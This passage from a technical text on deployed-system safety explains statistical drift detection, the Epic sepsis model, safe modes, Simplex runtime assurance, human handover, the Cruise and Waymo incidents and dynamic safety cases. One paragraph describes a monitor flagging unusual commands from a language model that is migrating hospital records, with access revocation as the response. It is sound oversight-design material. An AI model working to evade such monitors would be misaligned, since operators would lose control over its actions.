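correct: 0.96 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.98

If the true rate is exactly 2 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 ÷ 0.98) = 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. Mathematicians call such a sequence a *martingale*, meaning that the expected next value always equals the present one. A gambler who starts with one coin in a fair game and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding 100. *Ville's inequality* states this for any threshold c:

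P(the score ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

Setting the alarm threshold at 100 therefore limits the lifetime probability of a false alarm to 1 per cent. The probability is even lower if the true rate is below 2 per cent.

If the true rate becomes 4 per cent as soon as the test begins, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of 0.04 × ln 2 + 0.96 × ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.0079 per case. It has to reach ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which takes about 580 labelled cases. The same calculation for other error rates shows how much depends on the choice of bet:

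| True error rate | Labelled cases until the alarm |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | Probably never |
| 3% | About 5,800 |
| 4% | About 580 |
| 8% | About 130 |

If the rate is below about 2.9 per cent, the score tends to shrink, so the claim can be false for years without an alarm. The hospital can reduce this problem by running two bets, each with half the starting stake, and adding their scores. If one bet is on 3 per cent and the other on 4 per cent, the hospital would detect a rate of 3 per cent after about 2,400 cases and a rate of 4 per cent after at most about 670.

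If the hospital confirms 50 randomly chosen cases a day, each two weeks after the prediction, the alarm comes 26 days after the error rate doubles. The first 14 of those days pass before any affected label arrives. If the model assesses 500 patients a day, it will have made about 260 additional errors by the time of the alarm. If doctors confirm only the doubtful cases instead of a random sample, the error rate among them is a poor estimate of the rate for all patients, and the 1 per cent guarantee no longer applies to the hospital's claim.

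### Cumulative sums, for a change that comes later

While the model performs well, the score keeps shrinking. After 5,000 cases at an error rate of 2 per cent, the score would typically be around 10⁻¹⁴. If the error rate then doubled, the score would take about 4,600 more cases to reach 100.

The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, prevents this by not letting the score fall below its starting point. It works with logarithms, so that multiplying becomes adding:

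Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(multiplier for case t))

In the example, each error adds 0.69 and each correct case subtracts 0.02, but the sum never goes below zero. With the alarm set at 4.6 and the sum starting at zero, the chart takes about 490 cases on average to detect a doubled error rate, even if the model has worked well for years. In return, the hospital gives up the lifetime guarantee, because even if the error rate stays at 2 per cent, the chart will raise a false alarm about once in 19,000 labelled cases, or roughly once a year at 50 cases a day. This is usually worthwhile for a model that will run for a long time.

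The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure offers a similar compromise. It adds up the evidence for a change at every possible starting time and raises an alarm when the total reaches c. If nothing has changed, a false alarm takes at least c cases on average.

### Conformal martingales and harmless shifts

The hospital's test needs a clear verdict of right or wrong. A *conformal test martingale* can also use the strangeness scores from conformal prediction. With n earlier cases and no ties, the p-value of a new case is:

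p = (number of earlier cases with a higher score + u) ÷ (n + 1)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model's errors grow, small p-values become more common, and the test can bet on this by multiplying its score by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.01 then multiplies the score by 1.49, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) relies on the same principle, with a martingale that should grow large only if new data differ from the training data.

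This basic version also reacts to harmless changes. WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, first reweights earlier cases to resemble the current inputs. If more young adults arrive, for example, earlier cases involving young adults count for more. An alarm then means that the new errors are unusual even compared with the reweighted cases. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. If both martingales react, the likely cause is a change in the inputs too large to adjust for. If only the main one reacts, the cause is probably concept shift.

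Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on US survey data about medical spending. In each of 200 runs, they presented 3,000 cases in sequence and changed the mix of people after the 500th. The change was harmless, since the prediction sets still contained the correct answer at least 90 per cent of the time. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but WATCH didn't.

For harmful concept shifts, they compared it with the test in Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas's *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). That test raises an alarm only when a risk chosen by the user, such as the error rate, has risen significantly. They limited each test's chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent.

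| Data | Average delay with WATCH, in labelled cases | Average delay with the risk-tracking test |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The advantage was much smaller when both methods were set only to achieve a long average time between false alarms (102 cases against 111, 156 against 154, and 143 against 193). An alarm from WATCH means the relation between inputs and outputs has probably changed, while an alarm from the risk-tracking test shows that the chosen risk has risen, which is closer to what a safety case needs.

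All these delays are measured in labelled cases, so a hospital would also have to add the time spent waiting for diagnoses. Earlier versions of the paper omitted a condition that one of its theorems requires. According to Prinster and colleagues, the condition holds for the tests they ran, so their experimental results remain valid.

### Looking for harm before the labels arrive

Methods that don't use labels cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the correct outputs for given inputs change but the distribution of inputs stays the same. The distributions of the model's outputs, confidence and internal values also stay the same, so these methods have no change to measure. They can help only when a harmful shift also changes the distribution of inputs.

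One approach is to train a second model to estimate the first one's errors and run a sequential test on the estimates. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), by Salim Amoukou and colleagues, uses this approach and aims to control the false-alarm rate. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes the estimate as a proxy for the true error. This proxy can also go out of date, because the second model was trained on old cases. Its error estimates would be as unreliable for the new bacterial strain as the first model's predictions were.

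Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, try to make the model contradict itself. Their method, CALD, is for prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which read a table of labelled examples and then predict new rows without further training. It works as follows:

1. Set aside a small group of labelled cases, the anchor.
2. Take a new, unlabelled batch and briefly retrain the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions for the batch while staying right about the anchor.
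3. Measure the remaining error on the anchor. With familiar data the two aims conflict, so the error stays high. With badly shifted data they conflict less, and the error falls.
4. Repeat this with K batches that are known to be normal, and raise an alarm if the error for the new batch is among the lowest, say, 5 per cent.

With K normal batches, the false-alarm probability is at most 5 per cent plus 1 ÷ (K + 1), or 6 per cent when K is 99. On 14 datasets, CALD detected harmful shifts at least as well as 15 other methods, and it had the best balance between detecting them and avoiding alarms during harmless shifts.

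The evidence is weaker than this sounds. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the anchor error falls only for extreme shifts, and the proof's condition held in none of the ten datasets where they checked it, although they observed the expected mechanism in nine. They also chose the learning rate for the main comparison using data they knew had shifted. A hospital wouldn't have such data before a shift happens, and the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover results obtained this way.

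The guarantee also applies only while the inputs stay the same, so a harmless shift can still trigger alarms. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives a related method a more useful guarantee, which limits false alarms as long as no shift has made the model worse. Either method could give a hospital a reason to label some cases sooner, but the hospital would still need the labels.

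### A sepsis model after its release

Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital records software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a regression with fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so it couldn't adapt to a hospital's patients or to changes over time.

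Researchers at the University of Michigan later tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured its *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18 per cent of patients and still missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 who had sepsis. About 12 per cent of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

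The gap was due more to how Epic labelled sepsis than to drift. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict what clinicians had already recognised. The researchers used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores from after the intervention. A drift monitor using Epic's labels could have reported steady, satisfactory accuracy for years.

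The inputs then changed with the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because COVID-19 patients were setting off too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during the pandemic and found that the number per day rose by roughly 40 per cent, although the hospitals had about a third fewer patients. Any hospital could have detected this rise within days, without labelled data. Such a rise is a good reason to investigate, but the count alone couldn't show how many of the additional alerts were false, because the remaining patients were sicker and some did have sepsis.

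Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and it is trained on each hospital's own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. Only the new version triggered alerts, while the old one ran in shadow mode on the same patients. The researchers set each version's threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

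| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest to highest of the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Patients above the threshold who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but most of its alerts still concerned patients without sepsis. The model produces a score every 15 minutes. If each score is judged separately, staff would have to investigate 24 to 69 warnings to find one followed by sepsis within four hours. The figures also exclude the 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available.

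The score threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to validate the model locally.

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version of Epic's sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, searched for studies up to that month and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the model, according to TechTarget.

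It is too early to know how well version 2 will perform over time. Wong and colleagues began collecting data immediately after each installation, for periods ranging from two months at Emory to about a year and a half in Oregon, and did not report separate results for early and late patients. Because of local training, each organisation now runs a somewhat different model, which can drift independently of the others. A hospital in Ohio therefore can't infer from a good result in Michigan that its own version is still accurate.

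## Designing safe modes and deciding when to enter them

An alarm is useful only if the system, or the people running it, can then do something safer than carry on. A *safe mode* is a restricted way of operating, or a stop, that a system enters when nobody can show any longer that normal operation is safe. Stopping nearly always works for the robot arm, but it works less well for a car in front of a fire station and not at all for an aeroplane in flight. Designers therefore have to choose a safe mode for each situation, make sure the system can reach it in time, and decide who may end it.

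### Five responses, from mildest to strongest

Suppose the shuttle town also runs a driverless bus on a country road, normally at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and fog begins to form. The operator could have prepared any of five responses:

| Response | What happens to the bus | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits | It drives more slowly | The instruments measure the fog correctly |
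| A simpler, verified controller | It only keeps its lane and brakes for obstacles | The sensors and brakes still work |
| Handover to a person | An attendant takes the wheel | The attendant is alert and has enough time |
| A controlled stop | It pulls into a lay-by | There is a lay-by within reach |
| Withdrawal of the function | The operator cancels the driverless service | Passengers can travel some other way |

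Tighter limits and a simpler controller are forms of *degraded operation*, in which the service continues at lower speed or with fewer functions. Withdrawal can also be partial. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

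The table lists responses from least to most disruptive, but a more disruptive response isn't necessarily safer. Sudden braking was the most common cause of injury among people who test automated cars, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. If the bus brakes hard in the fog, a lorry may also hit it from behind.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to install new control software in running plants without having to trust it. It is the best-known form of *runtime assurance*, in which a separate mechanism overrides a controller's commands when they would lead to danger. It has four parts:

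1. A complex controller does the normal work. It may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify.
2. A monitor checks the state of the system and the command that the complex controller proposes.
3. A switch passes this command on, or replaces it with a command from the fallback.
4. A trusted fallback, simple enough to verify, brings the system to a safe state or keeps it in one.

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes a similar arrangement but adds an input manager, which prepares and checks the data that the monitor uses. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended the standard to aircraft in general.

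The fallback must take over while it can still keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't broken any safety rule yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. In the paper's terms, the *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The *safe set* is the smaller set of states from which the system can obey the rules from then on. For a car that reacts instantly, brakes at a rate a and is a distance d from the wall, the safe set contains every speed v for which v² ≤ 2ad.

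The monitor checks the state only at intervals, so if it acts only when the car reaches the edge of this set, the car can leave the set between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common remedy of shrinking the set by the most the state can change in one interval.

Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, or have the monitor simulate the fallback's manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends safely. Calculating in advance makes the monitor fast, but for complicated machines the result is often much smaller than the true safe set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that how well engineers can describe the safe set limits how good the switching rule can be. If the set is too small, the fallback takes over when it doesn't need to, though this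 isn't dangerous in itself. Simulation avoids much of this problem, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that the fallback doesn't need to be proved safe in advance. At each step, their monitor checks the fallback's complete plan for reaching a safe state. If the new plan fails the check, the system follows the last plan that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The safety guarantee depends instead on the check and on the model that predicts the aircraft's movements.

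A command that is safe now can also remove a safe mode that the system will need later. If the bus takes a long detour around the fog, it may avoid every collision but no longer have enough charge to reach a lay-by. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this problem with a framework that checks whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle with a feasible route and enough of its budget.

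Simplex suits a product that changes often, mainly because engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again whenever they update the complex controller. The shuttle supplier, whose test hours start from zero every three months, could keep its evidence about the fallback. But Simplex works only if the monitor knows the true state of the system. A verified emergency brake can't help a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected, so Simplex protects much better against bad commands than against bad perception. Hobbs and colleagues don't regard it as a substitute for some confidence in the complex controller.

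### How much time the system has

A safe mode prevents harm only if the system reaches it soon enough:

detection + decision + manoeuvre < time to harm

The robot cell met this condition with only about 0.09 seconds to spare, until the security patch added 0.15 seconds of delay.

For a vehicle that brakes, it is easier to compare distances, because slowing down also postpones the collision. Suppose the bus needs 0.7 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance from 20 m/s is:

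20 × 0.7 + 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 14 + 33.3 ≈ 47 metres

If fog cuts reliable sight to 40 metres, the bus can't stop for an obstacle that appears at that distance, and would hit it at about 9 m/s. Its highest safe speed follows from setting the stopping distance equal to the sight distance:

0.7v + v² ÷ 12 = 40, so v ≈ 18 m/s

The operator has to cap the speed near 18 m/s before the bus enters the fog. The same calculation shows what other conditions would require:

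| Conditions, with 40 metres of sight | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| As above | 18.1 m/s |
| The detector takes half a second longer, to confirm what it has found | 15.9 m/s |
| The road is wet, and the bus brakes at 4 m/s² | 15.3 m/s |
| A remote person has to approve the braking, and the reaction takes 10 seconds in all | 3.9 m/s |

Confirming each detection reduces false alarms, but here it means the bus must drive more than 2 m/s slower. With a remote person involved, the bus could go no faster than a cyclist. All these speeds are for a stationary obstacle, and the bus would have to drive even more slowly if a cyclist might be coming towards it.

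The bus also needs a margin for the time between the monitor's checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the bus can accelerate at 2 m/s², a bus travelling at 20 m/s gets 2 metres closer to an obstacle between checks, and its stopping distance can increase by 0.8 metres. The monitor should therefore end normal operation when the bus can reliably see less than about 50 metres ahead, rather than 47.

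### Entering at one threshold and leaving at another

Because fog is patchy, the bus might measure sight distances of 52, 49, 51, 48, 53, 47 and 55 metres in succession. A single threshold at 50 metres would then make it change mode six times, which engineers call *chattering*. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chattering can wear out machinery and make a ride unpleasant. Drivers behind the bus would also struggle to predict its speed.

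The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using a stricter threshold for leaving a mode than for entering it. The bus could slow down when visibility falls below 50 metres and speed up again only after visibility has stayed above 60 metres for two minutes. It would then change mode once during those seven measurements, but it would sometimes drive slowly for a few minutes longer than necessary.

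A *latched* safe mode stays active until a separate release condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues mention several, including the end of a fixed period, the machine reaching a particular position, and a human operator's judgement after assessing the problem.

Who or what can end a safe mode should depend on what caused it. If the bus slowed down because of fog, it can measure whether the fog has lifted, so software can restore the normal speed. If the detection function and its monitor both restarted within the same second, no measurement shows that the cause has gone, and a named engineer should study the logs before the bus carries passengers again. After a collision, somebody has to find out where every person is before the bus moves. The manager who loses money while the bus stands still shouldn't make any of these decisions alone.

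A regulator that imposes a restriction usually decides when it ends. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that Waymo must first show the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions". Streetsblog proposes that regulators should know which actions remote staff can authorise, how the company logs those actions, and how quickly it can withdraw that authority.

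### Handing control to a person

Handover is attractive because people can deal with situations that nobody foresaw. But it assumes that the person is paying attention, and decades of research suggest that people are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for rare irregular movements, and they missed more of these movements after the first half hour.

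Drivers can lose attention much sooner. In 2019 a Tesla drove under a lorry in Florida ten seconds after its driver had switched on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. According to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, his hands were off the wheel for the last eight of those seconds. In a similar crash in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes. FreightWaves reports that the driver didn't touch the wheel in that time, although the official investigation recorded about 25 seconds of contact. Contact with the wheel is only an indirect sign of attention, but neither driver braked.

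An attentive person also needs time to take over. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6 seconds for those who had only been watching and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. At 20 m/s the bus travels about 120 metres in 6.1 seconds and more than 500 metres in 26.

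Drivers can take the wheel before they are ready to drive well. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from the automation. The UN's rules on automated lane keeping give the driver at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before the car may begin a stop. That is enough time for most people to take the wheel, but it may be too short for them to understand the traffic.

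More time doesn't help if the situation is confusing. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had more than four minutes before the aircraft hit the Atlantic, but they never recognised that it had stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

Remote drivers have the added difficulty of seeing the road only through cameras. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin while a remote operator was driving. In one, the car mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence after its safety monitor had asked for help. In the other, it hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. These crashes can't be turned into a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often its remote operators drive without incident. But they show that handing control to a remote operator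 can introduce a hazard as well as remove one.

On this evidence, designers shouldn't rely on a person to prevent a collision that is seconds away. The bus could still hand over to its attendant if a weather station reports fog five kilometres ahead, because at 20 m/s that gives more than four minutes' warning of a situation the attendant can easily understand. If the attendant doesn't respond, the bus needs to be able to stop on its own.

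### The minimal risk condition and the Cruise crash

In automated driving, the stop at the end of a failed trip is called a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, stresses that despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be objectively minimal.

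On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. Cruise later commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman used them to reconstruct what the car did:

| Time after impact | Event |
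|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Its software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants in Arizona connect. The car is already moving |
| 5.8 s | A wheel slips against her legs, and the car enters a degraded mode that gradually stops it |
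| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and she was severely injured. Without the degraded mode, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no broken hardware or software fault, so this was a functional insufficiency of the kind ISO 21448 covers. The car had already reached a stable stop after 1.78 seconds, but it moved again to reach another that its designers considered better.

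Pulling over is often sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise also had reason to favour it because the city had criticised the company for cars that blocked traffic. But the choice between staying and pulling over depended on diagnosing the collision correctly, which the collision itself made harder. The car's body largely hid the pedestrian from the laser sensors because she was so close. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't identify them. An error about the car's position also contributed, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

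Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision. A timer alone would be a weak safeguard, because it could run out while the assistants were still watching delayed video. A latched stop would be stronger, because the car would stay still until a person confirmed that nobody was underneath or close by. To confirm this, the assistants would need a view under the car or someone at the scene to look.

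Koopman advises readers to assume the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company paid for them and wanted to regain the public's trust. Some of Exponent's findings are also redacted. The main sequence of events is still convincing because it reflects so badly on the car.

### The San Francisco power cut

A car that waits for human approval can get stuck when no human is free to respond. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in congested streets.

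The figures came out at a city hearing in March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 cars entered the affected area and stopped 1,593 times. It puts the number of remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, at about 70. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stoppages as cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

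A simple model shows how quickly such a system can fail. Take 800 cars and 70 assistants who all serve San Francisco, and suppose each request takes one minute. (The times and request rates are invented.) On a normal day each car asks for help once an hour, so the assistants receive about 13 requests a minute. They can handle 70, so they are idle most of the time.

During the power cut, each of the 800 cars requests help after every nine minutes of driving. If none had to wait, they would soon make about 80 requests a minute, more than the assistants can handle. A queue forms and grows until enough cars are standing still to reduce new requests to 70 a minute. Each car then makes a request every 800 ÷ 70 = 11.4 minutes on average and spends 2.4 of those minutes waiting and being helped, so about 170 cars are standing at any moment.

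Those cars add to the traffic jam, which makes each scene harder to judge. If a request now takes two minutes, the assistants can handle only 35 a minute:

| | Each request takes 1 minute | Each request takes 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled per minute | 70 | 35 |
| Time from one request to the next | 11.4 minutes | 22.9 minutes |
| Time standing still per request | 2.4 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
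| Cars standing at any moment | 170 | 485 |

Doubling the handling time makes the delay almost six times as long. An operator that plans staffing from the average number of requests will overlook this, because it assumes the cars need help for unrelated reasons. The earlier calculation about the shuttle and its monitor made a similar mistake by ignoring that a shared power supply could disable both. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have had to free them in a particular order.

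The overload also affected the city's emergency department, which called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One of its staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo didn't suspend the service at once because its procedure was to take passengers to their destinations first, and because the electricity company's forecasts for restoring power were too optimistic. In Fortune (2025), Koopman calls this an "operational management failure" and doesn't think the cars' software failed.

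Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its product director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes most requests for assistance during such a power cut, but it also removes a check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. The company should therefore have evidence that its cars cross dark junctions safely without that check. The 7,000 crossings are initial evidence, although an assistant had confirmed some of them.

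The change may also do little in an earthquake or a flood, when cars would need help with other problems. Waymo says in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that it can add assistants as demand rises, but it declined to say at the hearing how many it has per car or when it would increase capacity. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

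Operators can prepare for the overload. For instance, once the queue exceeds a set length, the town's shuttles could finish their trips by routes without signals, park off the road and accept no new passengers. The operator would need a threshold for the whole fleet as well as one for each vehicle, since the cars in San Francisco together blocked the streets even though each one behaved cautiously.

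A whole fleet can also stop without human approval. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China, after what police called a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Stopping in the lane there left passengers with no safe way to leave on foot, although it would have been tolerable for one car on a quiet street.

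### Systems that cannot simply stop

A car or a helicopter can come to rest somewhere as its safe mode. An aeroplane has to keep moving, so its safe mode may be to circle at a safe height, which it can do only until its fuel runs out. If it is about to hit the ground, its fallback has to be a manoeuvre to avoid the collision.

The US Air Force's F-16s have a fallback called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). If the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a steep turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

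Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose requirements are, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a needless climb can be dangerous during landing or refuelling, and because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead others to switch it off, which would leave them with no protection. The designers therefore asked test pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided that an activation less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up would not count as a nuisance. By contrast, a lift door can reopen whenever there is the slightest doubt about safety, because people can take the stairs instead.

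Auto GCAS also stays inactive when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Doubt about the sensors is therefore a reason to leave the pilot in control rather than enter the safe mode, as the robot arm does.

Software that acts on other systems can have a similar difficulty. For example, a language model might be moving a hospital's patient records to a new database when a monitor detects unusual commands. If the operator stops it at once, some patients' records may be split between the two databases. A better safe mode would revoke the model's write access, restore the last complete copy, and keep the old database in use until a person has reviewed the commands.

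Switching off a medical device can harm patients. A pacemaker that stopped after an error could kill someone whose heart depends on it. While Abbott's pacemakers received the 2017 firmware update, they ran for a few minutes in a backup mode that lacked many of their normal functions but still paced the heart at a steady 67 beats per minute.

The harm from switching a system off is less obvious with software that advises doctors. Suppose a hospital's radiologists can read 200 chest X-rays a day with a model's help and 150 without it, and 200 arrive every day. If the model starts missing collapsed lungs and the hospital switches it off for a week, 350 X-rays will be waiting at the end, more than two days' work. That delay could harm a patient with a collapsed lung more than the faulty model would.

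The hospital could instead keep using the model only to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. Radiologists would ignore its judgement that an image is normal and read every image themselves. This is slower than using the model fully, but the most urgent patients are less likely to wait for days. Whether it is safer depends on how many collapsed lungs the model still finds, so the hospital should estimate that before it needs to choose.

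The fallback can also weaken while nobody is using it. After a few years the hospital may employ fewer radiologists, and the younger ones may never have worked without the model. The plan would still list them as the fallback, but they could no longer read 150 X-rays a day. The hospital can check for this by working without the model for one planned day every few months, with extra staff on call, and counting how many X-rays are still unread that evening.

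## Updating the safety case from operating data

Suppose the hospital tries its planned day without the X-ray model and the radiologists read only 110 images, but the safety case gives the fallback's capacity as 150. Every claim that depends on that figure is now doubtful, including how long the hospital can safely leave the model switched off. A *dynamic safety case* links claims to operating data, and people or software revise the claims when the data contradict them. Software can recalculate the numbers, but it can't judge whether the reasoning that uses them still makes sense.

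### From occasional maintenance to a continuous cycle

Safety cases needed maintenance long before the term "dynamic safety case" came into use. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect" in which a single change can force many others, because requirements, design, evidence and argument depend on one another. Standards told companies to revise their safety cases but gave little advice on how, and engineers could easily overlook a consequence when the documents were badly organised. In the hospital, the lower reading speed also affects the staffing plan and the choice between switching the model off and using it only to sort the queue.

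*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a talk to certification specialists, describes the traditional view that a safety argument shouldn't change often, because one that needs changing after operation begins was invalid from the start. That is fair if the argument contained a mistake, but less so if its assumptions were true at approval and became false later. For example, the radiologists may have managed 150 in the hospital's first year.

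Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed treating revision as a normal part of a system's life. Their cycle has four steps, which the hospital could apply as follows:

1. *Identify* the sources of uncertainty in the safety case. The figure of 150 came from radiologists who had all worked without the model.
2. *Monitor* the system and its surroundings. The hospital counts the images read on each planned day.
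3. *Analyse* the data and update confidence in the claims. At 110 images a day, a week without the model would leave a backlog of 630 images instead of 350.
4. *Respond* by changing the system, the safety case or both. The hospital could limit a shutdown to three days, or arrange for another hospital to read some of the images.

Denney and Pai later separated the parts of a safety case that should change often from those that shouldn't. The static part contains the argument and a model of how the safeguards reduce risk, and the dynamic part contains the measurements and indicators. New data enter the dynamic part continually, while people rewrite the static part only when the data no longer fit it. Each number in the argument should have an indicator, and each indicator should have a place in the argument, so that engineers collect only data that bear on a claim.

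Splitting the safety case into connected modules also helps contain the ripple effect. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines this modular approach with the 2015 proposal. The combination is intended for systems that rearrange their own components during operation and need a new safety assessment each time they do.

### An aircraft whose safeguards loosen one at a time

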